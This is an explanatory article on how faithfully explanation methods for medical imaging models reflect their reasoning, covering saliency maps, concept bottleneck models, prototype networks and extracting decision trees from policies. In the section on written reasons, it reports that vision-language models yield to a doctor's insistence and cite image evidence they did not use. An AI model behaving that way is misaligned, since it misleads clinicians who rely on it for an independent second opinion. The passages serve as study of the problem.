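Grad-CAM's last step adds the feature maps together, so the final heatmap doesn't show which pattern caused an area to be highlighted. This matters for conditions such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), which doctors often treat by inserting a chest drain. The 2026 review notes that some models have learned to recognise the drain instead of the collapse.

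Suppose one feature map responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds to drains and has a weight of 0.8. In one patient, the values in a certain cell are 5 for the lung edge and 0.5 for the drain, so the heat is 2.5 + 0.4 = 2.9. In another patient they are 1 and 3, and the heat is 0.5 + 2.4, which is also 2.9. Both heat maps have the same bright spot over the lung. But the second prediction rests mostly on a drain that a doctor has already inserted, and the model might miss the same collapse in an untreated patient. (The numbers are invented, and real feature maps rarely correspond to anything so easy to name.)

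Selvaraju and colleagues recognised that their heat map could locate a cat in a photograph but didn't show why the network had classified it as a tiger cat. They therefore multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, which traces gradients back to individual pixels and discards the negative ones along the way. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, highlighted the cat's stripes and pointed ears.

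For an image-less scan, developers could apply Grad-CAM to the crude picture inside the knee controller. But because of aliasing, a bright spot could correspond to two parts of the knee at once, so even its location would be uncertain.

### Scrambling the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps by replacing a network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting nearest the output. A fully randomized network has learned nothing, so a map that explained the original network should change.

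Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely did. The latter two methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects in a picture without a trained model. The fine detail that seemed to reveal the network's reasons may therefore have come largely from the photograph.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed a bird's outline after Adebayo and colleagues had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original. Someone looking at the map could easily have taken it for a valid explanation.

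Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks to memorise shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. If a network were trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses and its maps still looked plausible, those maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Later work made it harder to sort methods into good and bad, because a method's test result depends on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the correct object, and its maps for the trained network looked clearly different from its maps for a random one.

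Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran a scrambling test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. A method passed if its maps before and after scrambling were less alike than maps of two different patients. Grad-CAM passed, and so did the two methods that had failed on photographs. XRAI, which was best at locating disease, failed. A developer can't rely on a pass from someone else's images. Passing is also only a minimum requirement, since a map can depend on the model without marking what determined the model's output.

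### Comparing heat maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun and colleagues also measured how well eight saliency methods located pneumothorax and pneumonia. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises toward 1 as a map highlights more of the abnormality and fewer other pixels. For comparison, they averaged the locations marked in the training and validation images and used the result as the same map for every patient.

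| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Same average map for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

For pneumonia, the fixed map scored higher than seven of the eight methods, even though it contained no information about the individual patient. So a heat map over the lower lungs may look convincing mainly because pneumonia often occurs there.

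The maps also changed when Arun and colleagues trained the same kind of network twice. On a scale where 1 means identical, the outlines from two networks trained to locate pneumothorax had a similarity of 0.976, compared with 0.643 for XRAI maps and 0.176 for maps from the least repeatable saliency method. The two networks may have learned different patterns, so their maps could differ and still be faithful. But a doctor might see a different explanation after a software update even if the diagnosis stayed the same. Arun and colleagues recommend using a model trained for localization when a location is needed.

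Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared saliency maps with radiologists' outlines in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays to set the reference. Three others outlined them independently to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but its maps overlapped the reference 26.6% less on average than the second group's outlines did. For lung lesions, which are often small, the overlap was 76.2% less. Grad-CAM's overlap was higher than the radiologists' for two findings, including consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

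The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most puzzling. The model detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the hottest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The model may have used something else in the image, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong area. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge it is difficult to tell which.

This uncertainty affects every comparison with radiologists' outlines. If a model relies on a text marker in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map that highlights the marker will score worse than an unfaithful one that highlights the lung. These benchmarks therefore test how well a map shows where the disease is, but they can't establish whether it shows what the model relied on.

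### Hiding what the map marks

Erasing the pixels that a map marks as important tests faithfulness more directly. If the map is faithful, this should change the model's score more than erasing other pixels. But a black square in a scan is unusual, and the score may change only because the model never saw one in training. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, explains that this problem led researchers to fill the erased areas with more realistic values. It also describes an earlier benchmark that retrained models after removing the highlighted pixels, in which several methods did little better than ranking pixels at random.

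In *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025) pooled 67 studies of medical images. They defined fidelity as the correlation between the importance an explanation method gives to a region of the image and the change in the prediction when someone covers that region. LIME had a fidelity of 0.81, Grad-CAM 0.54 and SHAP 0.38. LIME may have an advantage in this test because it also calculates importance by covering regions.

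The pooled figures also need caution because the studies' results varied so much that one average is a poor guide to any particular model. Singh and colleagues also state that LIME and SHAP achieve only 30–40% fidelity, which contradicts their own figure of 0.81 for LIME. Their conclusion that explanations misrepresent the model in 55–68% of cases doesn't follow from the correlations, because a correlation of 0.38 doesn't mean that 38% of explanations are right. The review is better evidence that fidelity differs between methods and settings than that any one method is reliable.

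In *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, Jaheen (2026) separated the saliency map's errors from the model's, using 1,345 mammogram images containing cancers. Dense breast tissue and many tumours both appear white on a mammogram, so the tissue can hide them. The peak of the Grad-CAM map fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of images of non-dense breasts but 44% of images of dense breasts.

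Jaheen then replaced up to 20% of the breast pixels with values estimated from their neighbours, starting with either the most or the least highlighted. For all three saliency methods, starting with the most highlighted pixels lowered the score more in 94% to 99% of images. The maps therefore contained information about what the classifiers used, even though Grad-CAM's peak often missed the cancer.

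In another test, Jaheen filled in the cancer with surrounding tissue and compared the effect with filling in areas of the same shape elsewhere. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, which suggests that some maps missed it because the classifier was using other parts of the image. Correcting such a map to show the tumour would make it more plausible but less faithful to the classifier. Much of the 14-point gap in Grad-CAM's hit rate came from the higher share of calcifications in dense breasts, since all three methods locate them less well. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap to 7.6 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The study used digitised film from a single collection, so the figures may not hold for modern digital mammograms.

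In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested heat maps from vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. These models assign attention weights to parts of the image, and developers often display the weights as an explanation. The researchers divided each chest X-ray into 256 squares, covered them one at a time with grey and recorded how much the answer shifted. For the medical model MedGemma, the correlation between attention and the measured effect was −0.098, so the squares that mattered more tended to receive slightly less attention. Covering the squares in other ways did not make the correlation positive. On a second collection of X-rays it was +0.061, also too weak to be useful.

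Sadanandan and Behzadan also ran some of their tests on ordinary X-ray classifiers, to show that a good map can pass them. But the contrast with the vision-language models was modest. For one of these classifiers, Grad-CAM placed 20.9% of its heat inside the radiologists' outlines, compared with 21.4% for the best vision-language map. The covering experiment is stronger evidence against attention maps than the comparison with outlines.

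### Altering a scan until the answer changes

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to differ for the model to give another answer. To make one, developers train a generator, a network that produces realistic images, to alter a scan until the classifier's prediction flips. In a typical design, training minimises a total such as:

classifier error(x′, opposite answer) + λ × difference(x, x′) + μ × unrealism(x′)

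Here x is the original scan and x′ is the altered one. The first term pushes the classifier towards the opposite answer, the second keeps the altered scan close to the original, and the third stops the generator from producing an image that no scanner could produce. λ and μ control the balance between these terms. A person then compares the two scans and names what has changed.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used generated images alongside saliency maps in their 2021 study of Covid-19 models. Their generators turned X-rays of patients without Covid-19 into images resembling those of infected patients, and vice versa. Besides changing the lungs, the generators altered text markers and the edges of the images. The models could use such details because the positive and negative X-rays in the training data came from different sources. The models performed much worse on X-rays from other hospitals.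 According to the 2026 review for radiologists, models for pneumonia and Covid-19 have also relied on signs that staff used a portable X-ray machine.

In a later study, DeGrave and colleagues examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from lesions that resemble it. They generated counterfactual skin images and asked dermatologists to describe the differences. Some changes were to pigment patterns within the lesion, which dermatologists also use. Others were to the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph. A heat map would be a poor way to detect reliance on colour balance, because it affects the whole picture.

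Counterfactual images also have weaknesses. A generator may alter two features that usually occur together even though the classifier uses only one, and it can't reveal a feature it hasn't learned to draw. Generators that learn only to convert one group of images into another, as in the Covid-19 study, show what a classifier could use. To find out whether the classifier does use a suspected detail, such as the text marker, an auditor can change only that detail and run the classifier again.

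### Auditing a model and justifying a decision

These explanations have been more useful for auditing models than for justifying individual diagnoses. An auditor can look through explanations for hundreds of images, and a few strange ones are enough to suggest a hypothesis. If heat maps keep highlighting a text marker, the auditor can erase the marker, measure the effect and test the model on X-rays from another hospital. The explanation doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, because the auditor uses other evidence to test the hypothesis.

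A doctor with one patient can't do this. If the map highlights the corner of the X-ray, she has a reason to distrust the prediction, but Ghassemi and colleagues argued that a map highlighting the right organ gives her little reason to trust it. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that Saporta and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

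The auditor also benefits from seeing many maps. Even if each map has a fair chance of misplacing the evidence, an auditor with 200 images can estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, how often the maps highlight a marker, and then compare hospitals or groups of patients. Random errors partly cancel out over that many images, whereas a doctor looking at a single map may have one of the bad ones. If a method mostly traces edges, however, all 200 maps will be misleading in the same way and the errors will not cancel out, so auditors still need scrambling and removal tests.

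### Looking for features inside the network

A sparse autoencoder tries to identify the patterns that a heat map leaves unnamed. Inside a neural network, one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the numbers from one layer and rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a much larger set:

features: f = max(0, W·x + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = V·f + c

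training minimises: |x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features)

Here x is the list of numbers from the layer, and W, b, V and c are learned during training. The first part of the training target keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature. In a chest X-ray model, they might hope to find separate features for a collapsed lung and a drain, which would show which of the two had affected the model's output.

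The name is only a hypothesis about what the feature represents. To test it, researchers can switch the feature off and see whether the model's answer changes as they would expect from the name. The reconstruction is also imperfect, so the features may not capture part of what drives the answer.

Sadanandan and Behzadan describe an early medical use of the method. MedGemma sometimes changes its answer when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. Earlier work traced this behaviour to one sparse-autoencoder feature in layer 17 (the layers are numbered 0 to 33). After retraining with small adjustments to layers 15 to 19, the model changed its answers less often.

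The feature evidently helped developers decide where to intervene, but retraining five layers affects much more than one feature, so the improvement doesn't prove that this feature caused the inconsistency. The retraining also didn't make the model's heat maps faithful. On the first collection of X-rays, the correlation between attention and the squares that affected the answer was still slightly negative, at −0.050. The feature concerns the wording of questions, so a doctor could not use it to learn which sign of disease had led to a diagnosis.

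### Written reasons

A vision-language model can also justify its answer in words, for example by writing that the heart is enlarged because its outline takes up more than half the width of the chest. This sentence is easier to read than a heat map and states a reason, but the model can write it whether or not it used the outline of the heart. The imagined text generator attached to the knee controller has the same problem.

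A researcher can test a written reason by removing the evidence it mentions, for example by hiding the heart in a chest X-ray and checking whether the model's answer changes. A more drastic test is to remove the whole image. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that LLaVA-RAD, a model designed for chest X-rays, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, and that hiding parts of the X-ray also had almost no effect. They did not evaluate written reasons, but their results imply that if this model attributes its answer to something in the X-ray, that explanation will usually be wrong about how it reached the answer, even when the patient does have the finding it describes.

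Asking a question in several ways does not reliably show whether a model uses the image, because a model that ignores the image can still answer very consistently. Sadanandan and Behzadan found that models less sensitive to rewording also tended to use the image less. In one retrained version of MedGemma, up to 77.9% of answers stayed the same without the X-ray. A doctor who tested such a model by rephrasing her question could become more confident in it for the wrong reason.

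The user's words may also influence the answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite research in which medical vision-language models under social pressure tended to agree with the user rather than rely on the image. If a doctor insists that she sees pneumonia and the model changes its answer to match, its explanation may still cite a shadow in the lung. The actual cause would be her insistence, so what looks like a second opinion would only repeat hers.

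Some models do use the relevant part of the image, at least on some data. Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the area that radiologists had marked and compared the effect with hiding an area of the same size elsewhere. In one collection of X-rays, hiding the marked area had a much larger effect on the answers of CheXagent, another chest X-ray model. In a second collection, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. A hospital that wants to rely on such a model's written reasons would therefore have to repeat the test on its own X-rays.

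## Tests of imaging models built around a readable step

An explanation added to a finished model can be unfaithful because the model reaches its answer without it. Some developers instead make the decision pass through something a clinician can read, such as a tissue map, a list of named findings or a comparison with stored cases. Rudin's argument for using such models depends on whether they can be as accurate as opaque ones.

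### A tissue map before the diagnosis

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that the AI company DeepMind developed with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are three-dimensional images of the retina made with reflected near-infrared light. Eye clinics use these scans to decide how soon a patient needs to see a specialist.

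A first network turns the scan into a map that assigns every point to one of 15 classes, which include healthy tissues, signs of disease and image artefacts. A second network receives the map instead of the scan, returns the probability of each diagnosis, and recommends an urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation only. To train the first network, people outlined tissues by hand in 877 scans, marking about three of the 128 slices in each. The second network learned from the maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions.

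The team tested the system on 997 other patients, using their later medical records to establish the correct referral. The system was wrong in 5.5% of cases, and it never recommended observation only for a patient who needed an urgent referral. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The best two specialists were wrong in 6.7% and 6.8% of cases, and the other six experts did significantly worse than the system. When all eight could also see a photograph of the retina and the clinical notes, five came close to the system's performance and three still did worse.

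To measure the map's effect on accuracy, De Fauw and colleagues trained another network to predict the referral directly from the scan. Both systems were wrong in 5.5% of cases, so the map made no measurable difference for this task.

The readable step was most useful when the scanner changed. On scans of 116 patients taken with another manufacturer's machine, the original system gave the wrong referral in 46.6% of cases. The maps showed that these errors arose because the first network had mistaken unfamiliar-looking tissue for extra layers of the retina. Maps from the system's five versions of that network also differed strongly from one another on these scans. A clinician who looked at the maps would have had good reason to distrust the referral.

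The team then labelled tissues in 152 scans from the new machine and retrained only the first network. Errors fell to 4 in 116 patients (3.4%). Five specialists with access to the notes made between two and four errors each on the same patients. With so few patients, the system's true error rate could be from about 1% to 9%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. In a smaller check on 61 scans from a third type of machine, six labelled scans cut the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

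Retraining required no new scans with confirmed referral decisions. This makes adaptation easier, because a person can label tissue from the scan alone, whereas confirming a referral means finding out what happened to the patient. The experiment shows that a tissue map makes adaptation easy, but an end-to-end network might also adapt from a modest number of scans, so the map may not be necessary.

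The second network bases its answer on the map, unlike the clean picture that a hospital might add to the knee controller's file. But the second network is itself a deep network, so a clinician can check whether there is fluid under the retina but can't follow how the network got from the map to "urgent". The map is still useful in ambiguous cases, because a doctor can compare the five maps to see whether the difficulty lies in a particular patch of unclear tissue. Such cases are common. Even with all the available information, the eight experts agreed unanimously on only 63.5% of patients.

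### Naming the findings first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied a design that replaces the map with a short list of named findings, called concepts. The first part of the model takes the image and gives each finding a number. The second part calculates the diagnosis from those numbers alone.

In an invented example, a model assesses a breast mass from two findings, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). One finding is a spiculated margin, an edge with spikes radiating from it.

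score = −3 + 2 × (spiculated margin) + 1.5 × (irregular shape)

probability of cancer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

The model gives the margin 0.9 and the shape 0.8, so the score is −3 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 0 and the probability is 50%. A radiologist looks at the image and decides that the apparent spikes are only overlapping tissue. She changes the margin to 0, which lowers the score to −1.8 and the probability to about 14%. She could not have corrected a heat map this way, even if she disagreed with it.

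Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays and examinations from a study of osteoarthritis. The models first predicted ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, then used them to predict a severity grade from 0 to 3. The best concept models had a root mean square error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for a standard network that went straight from X-ray to grade. This measure is roughly the typical size of a mistake, with large mistakes counting extra.

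The researchers then simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing the model's numbers with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten findings reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues think a radiologist working with such a model might outperform either one alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people. The simulation supplied the recorded value for every correction, whereas a busy doctor might leave a wrong number in place.

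An alternative is to train an ordinary network and then try to extract the findings from its internal numbers. This was less accurate, with an average error in the findings of 0.68 for the best extraction method, compared with 0.53 for concept models. Even a successful extraction would not let the radiologist change one finding and see the effect on the diagnosis.

### When a number means more than its name

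The radiologist's correction makes sense only if the 0.9 describes the margin and nothing else. Whether it does depends partly on training. Developers can train the two parts separately, using radiologists' findings as the target for the first and the input for the second. Or they can train both together to minimise a combined total:

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings

When λ is small, training favours whatever improves the diagnosis, even if the findings become less accurate. Suppose the breast model learns to score spiculated margins 0.9 when the rest of the image suggests cancer and 0.6 when it does not. A radiologist would read both scores as "spiculated", and a test with a threshold of 0.5 would count both as correct. But with the shape score still at 0.8, the probability of cancer is 50% when the margin score is 0.9 and 35% when it is 0.6. The margin score now also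 carries diagnostic information from the rest of the image.

Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using findings such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the named findings covers. If the model detects some sign of spread in the biopsy, it may store that information in the number for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then also erase the information about spread, and the recommendation could change for a reason unrelated to grade.

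Accuracy figures do not reveal the problem, because leakage can raise the accuracy of the diagnosis while leaving the findings apparently correct. One way to detect it uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), a finding leaks information about the diagnosis when

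I(predicted finding; diagnosis) > I(true finding; diagnosis)

Suppose half of all masses are cancers, and 80% of cancers but only 20% of benign masses have spiculated margins. The true margin then provides about 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis. If the model's number for the margin can be used to classify 90% of cancers and 90% of benign masses correctly, it provides at least 0.53 bits. The extra 0.25 bits can't have come from the margin. Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage between findings, where the number for the margin provides more information about the shape than the true margin does.

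*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes another test, which focuses on findings that should be of little use for predicting the diagnosis. The researchers rank the findings by how closely their true values correlate with the diagnosis, starting with the weakest. They then train one simple classifier on the true values and another on the model's numbers for the same findings. If the second classifier predicts the diagnosis better, the model's numbers contain information beyond the findings themselves.

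Developers can also correct the findings and see whether the diagnosis improves. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 for the knee X-rays, replacing the model's numbers with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. Parisini and colleagues consider the response to corrections the only robust sign that a concept model is interpretable, and they report that their leakage scores predict this response well.

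A low leakage score does not by itself show that a model bases its diagnosis on its findings. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, and the one with by far the lowest score predicts the diagnosis from the image instead of the findings, so its findings contain no hidden information. Scores can also vary with how they are estimated. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier used to detect the extra information, and they tested the measure mainly on artificial data.

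The surest way to prevent leakage is to train the two parts separately and round every finding to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second part. But rounding also discards legitimate information about uncertainty. In the breast example, rounding 0.9 and 0.8 up to 1 gives a probability of 62%. A margin score of 0.51 would give the same probability, even though that score barely separates the margin from a smooth one.

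The retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues has some protection against leakage because its first network learned from hand-drawn tissue outlines. That training did not reward the network for putting hidden clues about the referral in its tissue map.

### Resemblance to stored cases

Radiologists also compare a new image with cases they remember. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built a network that makes similar comparisons for mammograms. It classifies the margin of a breast mass as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (spiky), then uses that classification to estimate the probability of cancer.

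The network divides the area around the mass into a grid of 14 × 14 cells and describes each cell with 512 numbers. It also stores 11 prototypes, each taken from a real training image and representing one type of margin. It compares every cell with every prototype:

similarity = log[(d + 1) ÷ (d + ε)]

Here d is the squared distance between the two lists of 512 numbers, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A close match with d = 0.1 has a similarity of about 2.4, while a poor match with d = 10 has a similarity of about 0.1. For each prototype, the network averages the nine most similar cells. It combines these averages into a score for each type of margin, and a logistic regression converts the three margin scores into a probability of cancer. The doctor can compare the highlighted part of the new mass with the stored case it resembles.

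The first version classified margins accurately on held-out images but matched parts of the image unrelated to the margin. The team could see this because the model displays the areas it matches. A radiologist then marked the relevant edges in 30 images, and the researchers changed the training to penalise matches elsewhere. Accuracy and explanations both improved. Like the asthma case, this shows how a readable model can help its developers before any doctor uses it.

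The abstract reports no loss of accuracy in classifying margins compared with an opaque network trained on the same data. The comparison slightly favoured the opaque network, because the researchers chose the version that did best on the test images. However, 78 test images are too few to rule out a difference of several points. The team also excluded masses with obscured margins, because obscured margins give little indication of whether a mass is cancerous. These made up 579 of the 1,136 images, so the test covers less than half of the masses the hospital collected.

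Grote reports that radiologists predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.91 and that the model's AUROC was about 0.07 lower. If half of the 78 masses were cancers, the margin of error around the model's score would be about ±0.09, so chance could explain much of the gap. The model's design may also contribute, because its probability of cancer depends only on the three margin scores, whereas a radiologist can also consider the shape of the mass and anything else in the image.

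Barnett and colleagues argue that a probability of cancer rarely helps on its own, because doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 2%. By that rule, the radiologist who lowered the invented probability from 50% to 14% would still order one. She can compare a description of the margin with her own reading, which might change her mind about whether the risk is above 2%.

Grote thinks this kind of model has a clear advantage over saliency maps because it follows the norms of clinical reasoning. But he notes that nobody has shown that it reduces diagnostic errors when doctors use it. He also wonders whether building a map of relevant areas into a network's last layers is really different from adding one afterwards. It is different in this design, because the network calculates its prediction from the similarities and could not produce one without them. A Grad-CAM map could be deleted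 without changing the prediction.

Part of the process remains opaque, because the 512 numbers come from an ordinary deep network and nobody can say exactly what each one measures. Two patches of tissue might count as similar because both have spikes or because both are unusually bright, but the doctor sees only that the network matched them. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns that prototypes need careful design to avoid misleading matches, and advises doctors to ask how developers chose and validated them. Yang, Kishore and colleagues (2024), in *FPN-IAIA-BL*, developed a later version with prototypes of several sizes, which lets the model compare broad outlines and fine details.

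### Accuracy on the same data

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* calls the trade-off between transparency and performance "increasingly contested". The fairest way to measure it is to train a readable model and an opaque one on the same images. The table lists the results of such comparisons. It includes one on photographs of birds because that comparison shows when a readable model can perform worse than an opaque one.

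| Task | Readable model | Opaque model | Result for the readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral from retinal scans (De Fauw and colleagues) | 5.5% wrong | 5.5% wrong | Matched |
| Severity of knee arthritis (Koh and colleagues) | Error of 0.418 trained together, 0.435 trained separately | Error of 0.441 | Won slightly when trained together, otherwise matched |
| Margins of breast masses (Barnett and colleagues) | No loss observed | Same data | Matched, in a small test |
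| Species of bird (Koh and colleagues) | 19.9% wrong trained together, 24.0% trained separately | 17.5% wrong | Lost |

On knee X-rays, the concept models learned from radiologists' findings as well as grades, while the opaque model learned only from grades. Koh and colleagues also trained an opaque model to predict the findings as a side task, without basing the grade on them. Its error was 0.425, so most of the concept models' advantage probably came from the extra labels, not the readable step. On the birds, the same kind of extra labels reduced the opaque model's error to 16.2%, which widened its lead over the best concept model to 3.7 percentage points.

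Leakage may also have affected the bird results. The concept model trained as a whole, with a λ of 0.01, made fewer errors than the separately trained one but benefited less from corrections. It also predicted the birds' features slightly more accurately, which again shows that accurate findings do not rule out leakage. Koh and colleagues suspect that the smaller benefit was partly due to the rather arbitrary way they entered the corrections, so leakage is plausible but not established.

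More flexible designs raise the same doubt. Concept embedding models represent each finding with a list of numbers instead of one, and they often match the accuracy of opaque models. Parisini and colleagues dispute the inventors' claim that these models avoid the trade-off between accuracy and readability, having found that the performance came mainly from extra information about the answer stored in those lists. A comparison that shows no loss of accuracy should therefore include a test for such leakage, because the readable model may have matched the opaque one by becoming partly opaque itself.

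A readable step can also improve accuracy, particularly when data are scarce. On the knee X-rays, a concept model trained on a quarter of the data did about as well as the standard network trained on all of it. Koh and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified mathematical model, in which both the findings and the diagnosis depend on the input in a linear way and the diagnosis depends on nothing but the findings. With plenty of training data:

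excess error with findings ÷ excess error without them ≤ [(k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²] ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Excess error is the part of the error that better training could remove. The input consists of d numbers, there are k findings, and σ_C² and σ_Y² measure the random noise in the findings and the diagnosis. With 10 findings and 1,000 input numbers, if σ_C² is 1 and σ_Y² is 9, the ratio is at most (0.09 + 1) ÷ 10, or about 0.11. If the two noise values are reversed, the ratio can be as high as 0.90. A readable step therefore helps most when there are only a few findings and people can judge them consistently.

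A model that relies on named findings may also transfer better. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The standard network got 62.7% of the birds wrong, and the best concept models got 48.2% wrong. Several species share a feature such as a black wing, so that feature appeared against many backgrounds and the model could not learn to identify it from the background. The same reasoning might apply to hospitals whose X-rays contain distinctive markers, but only if the markers are less closely associated with the findings than with the diagnosis.

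Grote thinks such benefits make small differences in benchmark scores less important. He cites a review which found that the top medical imaging models on one data set often performed erratically on another, and he would accept somewhat lower accuracy for a model whose behaviour is stable and well understood. He also describes BagNets, networks that score small patches of an image separately and add up the scores to get an answer. A map of the patch scores therefore shows faithfully how the network reached its answer. BagNets came close to the best deep networks on everyday photographs.

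However, Grote treats the trade-off as an empirical question that a new opaque model could reopen at any time. The medical comparisons in the table show that a readable step need not reduce accuracy for some well-understood tasks, but they date from 2018 to 2021. Opaque models have improved greatly since then, so the comparisons do not show how models with a readable step compare with the strongest opaque systems of 2026.

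A readable step may also require extra staff time, even where it doesn't reduce accuracy. Someone had to outline tissues in 877 retinal scans, grade ten findings on thousands of knees and mark the edges of breast masses. Koh and colleagues point out that this can still be worthwhile in medicine, where asking a doctor to record more about an image she is already reading may cost less than collecting another case.

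### Findings that nobody has named

All three designs depend on what people can already describe. The knee X-rays are an especially favourable case, because radiologists grade severity from the same findings the concept model predicts. The retinal map also contains what doctors need for a referral, which is probably why the network that skipped it did no better.

Diagnosing other diseases may depend on signs that no one has named. De Fauw and colleagues note that their map gives each point only one label, so it might omit information needed elsewhere, such as subtle variations in texture or signs of inflammation. They suggest adding more labels or continuous measurements to the map. A prototype can display an unnamed pattern, but Barnett and colleagues still relied on radiologists to define the types of margin and mark where they appear. Grote questions whether their approach would work where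 medical knowledge is less complete, as in predicting how a disease will progress.

Developers can add a direct connection from the image to the diagnosis to capture what the named findings miss. This can restore accuracy, but Koh and colleagues observe that a doctor can then no longer correct one finding cleanly, because the direct connection may carry the same information. If she sets "spiculated margin" to 0, the model may still respond to the spikes in the image. Without the connection, an incomplete list of findings either limits accuracy or, as Parisini and colleagues found, encourages leakage.

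The image-less MRI controllers are a difficult case because none of the named steps exists in k-space. A developer could require the knee controller to report findings such as the tear's position and length before giving a diagnosis, and train it on labels from complete scans. But the radiologist would have no good image to check those findings against, so she could read them but not correct them.

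The list of known findings can grow. Grote suggests using opaque models for discovery and simpler ones for practice. If an opaque model consistently outperforms a readable one on the same scans, researchers can look for the pattern it uses, name it and test whether doctors can recognise it. They could then add it to the readable model as another finding.

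## Ways to make a learned controller inspectable

A doctor can check a diagnosis against one image, but a controller makes a series of decisions, so she may also want to know why it chose this action now and what the action is for. She can learn part of this from the reward, which the designers write down before training. Anyone can look up that the AI Clinician was rewarded for patients' survival at 90 days. But the reward doesn't show how a particular dose of fluid is supposed to help a patient survive, or whether the trained policy earns its reward in a way that makes medical sense.

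### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether blood pressure is below a certain value, and every branch ends in an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method that copies a trained neural network into such a tree:

1. Let the network control the system for several runs and record every state it reaches.
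2. Label each state with the action the network chooses there.
3. Draw a training sample from the records, favouring states where the choice of action matters most.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
5. Let the new tree control the system, label the states it reaches with the network's choices, and add them to the records.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

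Step 5 is necessary because a tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would never have reached. For example, a tree that gave too much fluid would soon have to treat patients with fluid in their lungs, and it would need to have learned how.

For step 3, VIPER weights each state by how much a bad choice would cost:

weight(state) = Q(state, network's action) − Q(state, worst action)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Q values for a stable patient range from 88 to 90, while those for a patient in shock range from 10 to 60. The weights are the widths of these ranges, 2 and 50, so the shock state appears in the sample 25 times as often. A small tree can then use its few questions on states where mistakes are serious.

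Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on games and simulated machines. A tree with one question balanced a pole on a moving cart perfectly. For the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points), while an older copying method that ignored the weights needed 7,967. For a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned about 4% less reward than the network.

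Software can check a 769-node decision tree even though it is too large for a person to hold in mind. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state in Pong could change before the tree chose a different action. This took under three seconds per state. The same check on a neural network took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four states and was unfinished after an hour for the fifth. An engineer could also search a medical decision tree for every branch that recommends vasopressors at normal blood pressure.

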